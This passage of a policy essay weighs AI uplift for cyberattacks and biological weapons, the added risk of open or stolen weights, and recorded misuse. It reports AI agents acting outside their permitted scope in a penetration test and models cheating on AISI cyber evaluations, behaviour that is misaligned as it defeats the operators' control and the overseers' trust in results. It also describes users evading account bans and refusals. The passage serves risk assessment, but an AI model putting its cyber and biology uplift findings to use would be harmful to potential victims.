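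Safeguards also hindered people in the RAND trial. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and about a fifth needed three or more follow-ups after a refusal. Active Site's participants, by contrast, worked with the companies' safety classifiers off. The RAND trial may therefore understate how much the same models could help someone who had the weights and faced no refusals. But refusals are unlikely to explain why almost nobody finished the harder chains, since half of the people with AI were never refused.

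### Whether AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied a more limited kind of help. Their 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code that mid-2025 models had written or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks.

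A second analysis, which combined the effects task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. Che and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to having only eight tasks, which is reasonable because both analyses found an effect in the same direction. The effect is probably real, but it amounts to an extra step, which is much less than a completed attack.

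Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. If the researchers ranked people by their results without the code, some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because people who do badly through bad luck tend to do better next time. The finding still agrees with RAND's tentative evidence that novices gain more.

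A large competition suggests that AI agents help elite teams more than less-skilled ones. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a comparison by the training company Hack The Box of 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. The teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the elite teams with agents may have been better to begin with.

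Both patterns could still be real. On an easy task, a skilled person will probably succeed without help, so they have little to gain. On a hard task, somebody has to direct and check the large amount of work that agents produce, and a beginner may waste hours following a bad lead. Whether this remains true depends on how much direction the agents need.

### RAND's follow-up with agents

RAND then ran the same challenges with AI agents instead of recruited participants. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, an agent that can run commands on a computer, with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge, including those that almost no one in the trial had solved.

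| | Trial with people | Follow-up with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 157 people, half with AI chatbots | AI agents that RAND's researchers instructed |
| Models | Leading models up to August 2025 | Publicly available models of April 2026 |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | Agents solved all of them |
| Random assignment | Yes | No |

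Using the models cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and they had to step in only occasionally, when a process stalled. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that neither novices nor fairly advanced users could manage with the chatbots of 2025.

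The contrast is much more informative than a comparison of two unrelated tests because the challenges were the same. But it doesn't measure uplift in the same sense, since no group of novices attempted the challenges with an agent. The claim about novices is an inference from how little the researchers had to contribute. It is fairly safe for these challenges, though a real beginner might not notice a stalled process or might get stuck on the installation. Sperisen and colleagues note that chatbots can help with installation too.

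Between the studies, the models improved and also went from advising a person to acting as agents. RAND could separate the two effects by running the 2025 models as agents, or by giving novices the 2026 models as chatbots. Other tests show that the models themselves improved considerably. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports that 93% of models failed to develop an exploit in an earlier round of tests by the security company Forescout, while half produced a simple one on their own in 2026.

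The agents' speed may be slightly misleading. In one case, an agent used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. AISI has also found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations, so a solved challenge doesn't always mean that the agent completed the intended attack. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole difference between the agents and the human participants.

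### Attacks on simulated company networks

RAND's challenges were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the attacker must retrieve hidden data from a vulnerable system. A real attack usually involves many more steps across several machines. AISI tests such multi-step attacks on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete one range, a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected users, was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, which had solved RAND's challenges easily. An agent can therefore do very well on separate exercises and still get stuck halfway through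 a longer attack.

The network was also an easy target because it had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize models for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

By December, AISI had a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no route the designers had deliberately left open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

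AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not apply directly to the public versions. A mistake in the setup also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching, both reasons for caution in applying the result to a well-guarded company. Still, the result makes the assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* out of date. According to TechInformed, that report emphasised that AI systems were not reliable enough for long attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

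Zero Energy also goes beyond the original argument about files that can't be recalled. The models had no planted route to follow, so they had to find their own ways in. IAPS reports that Opus 4.6 had found over 500 software vulnerabilities, while reported AI discoveries through most of 2025 were in the single or double digits. A model that can do this can produce new dangerous files as well as make existing ones usable.

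Attackers can also get better results by paying for more computing. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. Money can thus replace some skill, as it can when a criminal group hires an expert, but a model can also be copied.

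### Advising a person and replacing one

A chatbot can help a novice only to the extent that its advice is right and the novice can carry it out correctly. The second condition doesn't apply to an agent that does the work itself.

Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, none of which can be retried. The model is right about each step with probability a, and a person carries out good advice correctly with probability h. The chance of finishing is then (a × h)¹⁰ if the model advises a person, and a¹⁰ if it works as an agent and carries out the steps itself.

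| Model's accuracy per step (a) | Novice following advice (h = 0.8) | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 90% |

Improving the model from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the agent's success rate from 60% to 90%, but the novice still fails nine times out of ten. A trial that gives novices a chatbot may therefore show little uplift even when the model can do the job alone. The desk study by Scale AI and SecureBio found the same problem in biology, where on most of the tests the best model working alone beat the novices who used models.

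The calculation leaves out that people can also improve on an agent's work. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied *penetration testing*, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They matched 40 participants in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair an agent that ran a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours. They also ran the agent alone once.

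| | People with the agent | People without it | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings (average for people) | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Score for severity (average for people) | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had more findings and a higher score, but the best individual score came from someone working without AI. The agent alone found more weaknesses than the average participant, but it kept working on the outer part of the network and never got inside.

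Participants often redirected the agent when it was stuck. They intervened 1,131 times, or about seven times an hour each. When the agent reported to one participant that no options were left, the participant asked it to explore further anyway and later got into the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar assessment and stopped. Knowing when to persist is part of expertise, and the participants had more expertise than a complete beginner would.

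The study tested one model on one network, and a single run by the agent is limited evidence. AISI's results show that stronger models can get into a network without a skilled supervisor. The need for one is therefore probably temporary and specific to particular models, though it may last longer against systems with active defenders. Supervision also provided little control over what the agent did. Participants with the agent took 505 actions outside the permitted area, compared with 8 by those without it, and four participants accounted for most of the 505.

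Replacing people with AI agents changes who might attack and how many succeed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that a shortage of experts is one reason cyberattacks have rarely had broad strategic effects, and that agents will ease this shortage. This mainly concerns states and other groups that already have experts. But in its analysis of real misuse, Anthropic found that even attackers without top skills can now work across every stage of an attack.

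The July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* predicts that people will pass around open models without guardrails, as script kiddies pass around hacking tools. It goes too far in calling such models just as good as the leading ones, since AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models in cyber ability. The prediction doesn't depend on that claim, because a weaker model can still be good enough to attack a poorly defended network.

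A companion essay, *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, adds that long professional training instils a moral code, which is why murderous doctors are so rare. If so, a person who gets the ability without the training also misses the restraint. But few people want to commit such crimes, and the process of qualifying may screen out some who do, so the rarity of murderous doctors is not enough to show that training instils restraint. Scientific training did not restrain Aum Shinrikyo's lead biologist.

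### Biology still needs hands

Agents can already take over some of the computer work in biology, but making anything from a design still requires a person or a machine in a laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider the skill to carry out complex procedures one of the main barriers for novices. They note that governments can control the supply of fissile material for nuclear weapons, while the starting materials in biology are often abundant in nature. Removing the skill barrier would therefore leave fewer barriers in biology than for nuclear weapons.

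The DNA assembly results that Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed give a rough idea of how much a robot could add by replacing human hands. Only 12 of the 77 beginners with models succeeded, but 29 had a workable plan, so a flawless robot carrying out those plans would have raised the success rate from 16% to 38%. If the models had also given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, the rate would have been 78%. Without the robot, better planning would have raised the rate from 16% to about 32% at most, by the earlier estimate. Real robots fail too, so the robot figures are upper limits, but the results suggest that better advice and a robot together would help much more than either alone.

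Laboratory automation has not yet made this combination routine. Anthropic has opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for AI agents to operate physical devices safely, to a first group of research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. The standard is still in preview, which suggests that connecting an agent to laboratory equipment still takes work in most places. Specialists are likely to do that work, so automation will probably help trained scientists before it helps novices.

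Robots also differ from weights in that nobody can copy one by downloading a file. If a machine replaces a person's hands, part of what used to be skill becomes equipment, which a seller can refuse to supply. A company that runs an automated laboratory for outside customers could check what they order, as DNA suppliers are supposed to do. Such checks would need testing, because researchers easily got suspect orders past DNA suppliers in 2023.

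Even with a robot, an agent would learn more slowly in a laboratory than on a computer. A failed command usually produces an error within seconds, and another try costs almost nothing. Cells take days to grow, and a failed experiment uses up materials and may not reveal why it failed. Much of the agents' strength in computer attacks comes from trying many things quickly, so a model as good at biology as GPT-6.2 Astra is at hacking would still not finish a laboratory project in an afternoon.

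### Defenders can use the same models

The main reply to the cyber results is that defenders can run these agents too, and can run them on their own systems before attackers do. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave this out. They want future tests to include defenders who can detect and respond to attacks, although such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

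In the case study *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI describes how its engineers used leading models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems. They found and fixed several. The methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results. A small organisation without security engineers would probably get less from the same models.

Reviewing what the models find also takes work. In the penetration testing study, experts had to check 411 findings from people with the agent and 139 from people without it, and they rejected about a quarter of the 411. An attacker needs only one weakness that works, but a defender has to sort the real weaknesses from the false ones and then repair them.

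Of the 13 people who got inside the network with the agent's help, 12 used the same entry point. If attackers who use the same model tend to choose the same route, a defender who runs that model first has a good chance of finding and closing it. This would not stop everyone, because two people working without AI got in by another route, which none of the people with the agent managed to use.

Open weights also help defenders, including those who cannot send sensitive data to another company's servers. How far this offsets the danger depends on how quickly people install fixes. AISI recommends security basics such as regular updates and strict access controls, but many of the systems most at risk belong to people who neglect these basics. The benefit to defenders is even weaker in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine has to be developed,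 tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time.

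## What open or stolen weights add to access through a company

Most of the trials so far used hosted models, so they are evidence of how much a model can help but not of what changes when its weights are released or stolen. Premise 3 is that the help then stays available permanently and beyond the developer's control. How much this adds depends on how well companies control their hosted models and how closely downloadable models match them.

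### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, filter requests and answers, close accounts, strengthen safeguards when someone finds a weakness, and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options by releasing the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards built into the model, and one altered copy can reach many people.

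*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes two further losses. The developer can no longer trace a harmful use back to a source. It also can't correct a flaw for everyone at once, because users choose whether to install a new version, and someone who benefits from the flaw will keep the old one. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM series of open-weight models. Z.ai has a commercial interest in openness, so its agreement about these losses is stronger evidence than a critic's would be.

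Releasing or stealing a model's weights removes less protection if the hosted safeguards were already weak. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Moonshot was preparing to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

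Monitoring can catch misuse that refusals miss, particularly when someone needs the long, patient help that Amodei worries about. People with models in the Active Site laboratory trial averaged 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over 39 sessions. If a company had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing something wrong with each prompt, independently of the others, it would have a 59% chance of noticing at least once. A careful person could lower that chance by spreading the work over several accounts or by asking questions that look like ordinary research. But someone who runs the weights privately can ask any number of questions, and the developer will see none of them.

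### Weights compared with a genome or a protocol

A model's weights, like a genome, remain the same file after release, but what people can do with the weights changes because others can train the model further or connect it to better tools. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced person could get out of it, rather than by how it behaves on the day of release. AISI made no special effort to improve the two open models it tested in mid-2026, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate what the models can do.

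Later models also do the same work for less money. Using developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated the cost of running each model on AISI's simulated company network up to a fixed limit. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far on the network than the others, but on separate tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

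Those prices are for using someone else's computers. Anyone can open a genome on a laptop, but running a large model privately takes expensive hardware. Beam, which the US company Reflection released in November 2026, consists of about 501 billion numbers. Even compressed to four bits per number, the file takes up about 250 gigabytes, while the best graphics cards for home computers hold a few dozen. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 3 trillion numbers, would need around 1,500 gigabytes. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models is mostly a concern with well-resourced groups, which have the computing power and expertise to run and modify them.

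This weakens premise 3 for the people the argument is most concerned about. A beginner without much money would probably use the largest open models through a hosting company, which can also monitor accounts. Tse and colleagues regard these hosts, and the platforms where people download models, as the main remaining place for checks on customers. However, a customer can move from a strict host to a lax one, whereas only one company and its chosen partners can offer a closed model. Far more people can run smaller open models themselves, so the protection lasts only until a model of that size is good enough.

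Weights also go out of date in a limited sense, because an old model falls behind newer ones but keeps all of its ability. Its ability to carry out cyberattacks loses value as companies fix flaws, but a model that can explain a laboratory method today will still be able to explain it in 2036. An open model that is dangerous in biology would therefore probably stay dangerous longer than one that is dangerous in cyberattacks.

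### How far released models trail

The best models have consistently been closed. AISI measured how long open models took to match them at cyberattacks, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) made a similar comparison across several subjects. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

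| Open model | What the tests covered | Closed model of similar ability | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in cyber ability for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the results on separate tasks, because it comes from fewer tests. A model might also stall on the network because it can't keep track of a long plan, even if it has the skill for the next step.

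A gap of a few months between open and closed models can mean a large difference in ability when closed models improve suddenly, as they did in April 2026. GLM-5.2, released that June, scored about 21% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one will match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI does not make this forecast, and it cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

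AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as useful mainly because it gives time to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get equal ability without safeguards. A few months would help much less in biology, where defences take longer to build.

#### The assessment of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading US models. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. UK AISI and CAISI add that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in the 41 tasks, while the US models did so in 20 on average. On AISI's 32-step company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

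The ExploitBench result covers only one kind of attack on one piece of software, and the institutes call the assessment preliminary. They also tested the US models with the companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off, which was necessary to measure the models' full ability. The comparison therefore shows what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. Someone refused by a stronger hosted model may get more help from the weaker open one.

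Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access to them. AISI reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview three months earlier. Mythos Preview was more reliable, but an attacker who can make many attempts doesn't need a reliable model, so how far Kimi K3 trails the frontier is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous.

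### Theft, leaks and copying from answers

A thief could take a company's best model instead of waiting for the company to release an older one. The stolen model could even be one that the public can't use, as Mythos Preview was in April 2026. It would also come without the separate classifiers that run on the company's servers.

A theft would probably spread a model less widely than an open release, though. A government or criminal group that stole one would have good reasons to keep it to itself, and it would need the hardware to run it. The stolen model would be the strongest available, somewhat better than those released to everybody, but it would go to a few people who are already capable. The concern about beginners therefore applies mostly to released models, unless the thieves publish what they took.

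The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA showed how quickly weights can spread once they leak, though LLaMA was not the strongest model of its time and nobody had to break into Meta's systems. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights from a company as of December 2025, but a company may not notice a theft or may choose not to announce it.

A model's abilities can also spread without its weights leaving the company. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 lags so much in developing exploits. One plausible reason is that the copy learns only from the answers it receives, and hosted models often refuse to write exploits. If so, safeguards on a hosted model also keep some of its most dangerous abilities out of the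 copies. They would do little to keep out knowledge that the model gives freely, such as how to troubleshoot an ordinary experiment.

### The Llama 2 exercise

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, ran an early exercise on open weights using Meta's Llama 2, which is now far behind newer models. Kevin Esvelt, whose laboratory also ran the test of DNA suppliers, was on the team. The researchers gave 17 people in the Boston area, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, both the original model and a version altered so that it no longer refused requests. Participants had one to three hours to find out how a terrorist might obtain a historical pandemic virus, and they were supposed to state their pretended intentions openly.

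The original model almost always refused, and the altered one nearly always tried to answer. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful. Nobody got all the information they would have needed, although one person came very close. The models' false statements, including references to papers that did not exist, wasted a lot of the participants' time.

Everyone had both versions and could search the web, so no group had only the internet. The exercise therefore measured how much difference the refusals made, which matters for premise 3, but not how much either version added to a search engine, which is the question for premise 2. The RAND experiment of the same year was a better test of premise 2 because it had an internet-only group.

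Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that their participants could have found everything online, and they did not claim otherwise. They argued that models explain difficult subjects quickly and help people judge what is feasible, and that this ease affects what people attempt. Their exercise could not test this argument, but the later study by Scale AI and SecureBio supports the first part, since novices with models did much better there than novices with only the internet.

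The researchers also trained the altered model further on published virology papers, but this did not noticeably improve its accuracy. The result is weak evidence against the idea that weights keep improving after release.

### OpenAI's worst-case estimate for gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the most that a skilled, malicious user could get out of it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even in this worst case, gpt-oss did less well in biology and cyberattacks than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might marginally increase biological capability but did not substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

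This was a much better test than testing the model with its safeguards on, because it measured what a release makes available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's closed model, on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Other leading open models of the time did about as well. o3 was one of the models that helped novices in the study by Scale AI and SecureBio, so an open model nearly as good could probably give much of the same written help.

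That was acceptable only if o3's own level was safe to release permanently. OpenAI set one threshold for both hosted and open models. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open models, because their developers lose the controls that a host keeps.

### What is known about open models in biology

Government institutes have published much less about open models in biology than in cyberattacks. AISI's comparison covers only cyber ability, and AISI says it does not support inferences about anything else. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 does include biology, but it measured only how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often and more fully than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so a detailed wrong answer would count as a failure of safeguards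 even though it might set a beginner back by weeks.

The most detailed public comparison comes from a developer, Reflection. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models, including Beam, on four of SecureBio's written tests. The expert figures in the table are SecureBio's reference scores for biologists. The report uses only text in all four tests, leaving out images where a test has them.

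| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

On the test of human pathogens, the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%, well above the experts. This matters for premise 3 because a few companies no longer control access to the knowledge these tests measure. The usual caution about written tests also applies to open models.

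Open models also seem closer to the frontier in virology than in cyberattacks. In April 2026 SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 was the best or one of the few best models, closed or open, on its written tests. Beam equalled GPT-5.5's 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test in November, and GLM-5.2, which came out two months after GPT-5.5, exceeded it. But Reflection left out questions with images, which may be harder for models, so the real gap may be larger than these figures suggest.

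Most of the open models had weak safeguards even before anyone altered them. In another SecureBio test, Beam refused 65% of the high-risk biology requests, and ten of the 13 models refused 36% or fewer. Stronger refusals would still help against careless or unskilled misuse, but they offer little protection against a determined person who has the weights.

#### Reflection's trial with novices

Reflection also ran a trial to test whether Beam would help novices more than Kimi K3. It recruited 20 people with no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, with only their assigned model to help them. An expert marked the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work.

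Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person's score of 56 accounts for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift.

The trial is too small to support such a firm conclusion. Only one of ten people scored high, so the true share who could do as well might be anywhere from well under 1% to about 45% (95% confidence interval). No group used only the internet, so the trial measured the difference between two open models and not the uplift from either. The many zeros are some evidence that most novices can't get a good plan out of these models in an afternoon. But the argument about weights concerns someone who has months, and the person who scored 56 got much further than the rest in five hours.

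### Whether a release adds anything to what is already public

Releasing a model's weights adds little if an equally good model is already available for download. Developers use this counterfactual argument against concerns about a release. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that its model performed no better than similar open models on chemical and biological tests, and judged an open release unlikely to add catastrophic risk. Reflection used the same reasoning for Beam.

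The objection is right that withholding the tenth model of a given ability protects nobody if the other nine can't be recalled, and that it gives up the tenth's benefits. But it doesn't apply to the first open model to pass a dangerous threshold, because no equal is available yet. It also doesn't show that the existing models are safe, since a new release can leave the risk unchanged when that risk is already high.

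Comparisons of this kind can also let the standard drift. OpenAI said that gpt-oss might marginally raise biological ability among open models. Meta then used gpt-oss as one of the baselines for judging its own model, and Reflection later included it in the comparison for Beam. None of these decisions was unreasonable on its own, but small increases can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that every developer accepts a model up to 5% more capable than the best one already public. Ability could then double after 15 releases.

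Two models with equal test scores may also differ in who can use them, because a cheaper or smaller model is accessible to more people. Reflection reports that Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing that many models in its class need.

Defenders of openness reasonably argue that withholding the first model past a capability threshold only delays the result if other developers are a few months behind and continue to release their models. The delay could still be valuable if people working on defenses use it well, and it also gives people a chance to find out whether the ability is as dangerous as they feared.

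Moonshot has partly adopted such restraint. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Since closed models define that frontier, Moonshot could still publish the first open model with a dangerous capability under this aim, as long as a closed model already had it. Tse and colleagues go further and recommend that developers periodically review whether a series of releases, each acceptable on its own, has shifted the total risk.

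### The case for openness

The benefits of open weights, like the risks, come from the developer's loss of control. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. A business can build on one knowing that no provider will change or withdraw it. AISI, which warns about the risks, says some of its own safety research requires access to weights. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open model and adapt it to languages and professions that large companies neglect.

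Another argument for open weights is that they spread power. If only a few companies control the best models, they decide who may use them and for what. Open weights let researchers, smaller firms and poorer countries develop and study AI without asking for permission. Open models are widely used. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025. They also acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of how much economic value the most advanced open models create, so the benefits are at least as hard to quantify as the risks.

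The argument that open models help defenders is strongest in computer security. Moonshot says open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Tse and colleagues cite the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group Nvidia announced in July 2026, in support of using open models for defence.

Many of these benefits don't require a developer to publish its most capable model immediately. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access that depend on how safe a developer has shown the model to be. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders a head start and lets a developer stop if it discovers a problem, but it can't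 help if the problem becomes apparent after the last stage.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

If weights can't be recalled and their safeguards don't last, a developer can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material by filtering its training text. Tse and colleagues describe filtering as one of the most durable protections available for open models. In recent experiments, models trained on filtered data resisted attempts to restore the dangerous ability far better than models with only refusal training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

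Moonshot tried this in computer security by removing cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, so it failed twice as often. But it did better than its predecessor, because other improvements outweighed the filtering. Attacking software has a lot in common with writing it, so a developer can't completely remove a model's hacking skills and keep its coding skills intact.

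Filtering may work better in biology, where the most hazardous virology is a small and fairly distinct part of the literature that most users would never miss. Not all developers have tried this. Reflection filtered Beam's training data for content such as personal information and sexual material, and says that filtering aimed at individual harms will come in future models. Beam scored highest of the 13 open models on the human pathogen test.

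Tse and colleagues point out two limits of filtering training data. Researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities, so it is hard to decide what to remove. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a person gives it. The second limit complicates the argument about irrecallable files, because anyone can still supply the published genomes and methods that a developer leaves out of training. But a filtered model might still lack the judgement that those documents leave out, which it would otherwise have pieced together from thousands of other texts. If most of the uplift comes from this judgement, filtering could remove much of the uplift even though the documents stay public. No published trial has compared beginners using a filtered model with beginners using an unfiltered one.

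## Recorded misuse and the rarity of attacks

Premise 4 also depends on whether anyone wants to use a model's help to cause harm. The evidence comes from AI companies' reports of misuse, criminal investigations and the history of attacks.

### Five cases in biology

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's Claude models for work that could have supported biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published such evidence before. The report withholds the names of the institutions and countries, and calls the users working scientists without asserting that they intended harm.

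| Subject of the work | Claude's contribution | Effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing the chikungunya virus, at a military research institute | Editing of research documents | Blocked an earlier request for help with a grant application |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Study planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
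| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour | None |
| A catalogue of venom toxins, with software to optimise them for medical use | Help with building both | Very little |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Research help and progress reports | Very little |

The chikungunya request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies, but the operator regained access within days. The platform also sent another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not say which model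 this was or whether it answered. A strict company's refusals achieve little while a more permissive model of similar ability is available.

In the two toxin cases, the classifier let most of the work through because Anthropic designed it to stop novices from obtaining known weapons. The company concluded that it can safely offer advanced biological help only to users whose legitimacy it has checked.

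#### What outside experts doubted

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder interviewed, said it was impossible to determine whether the research was related to a weapons programme. The viruses and toxins already threaten public health in parts of the world, and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. To judge a project, Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. The scientists' efforts to get around Anthropic's controls could be a sign of secrecy, or equally a sign that scientists in blocked countries want the best tools available.

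In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, describing the users as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". The published cases do not support so strong a description. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. In a separate 30-day check of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

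#### Help for people who were already trained

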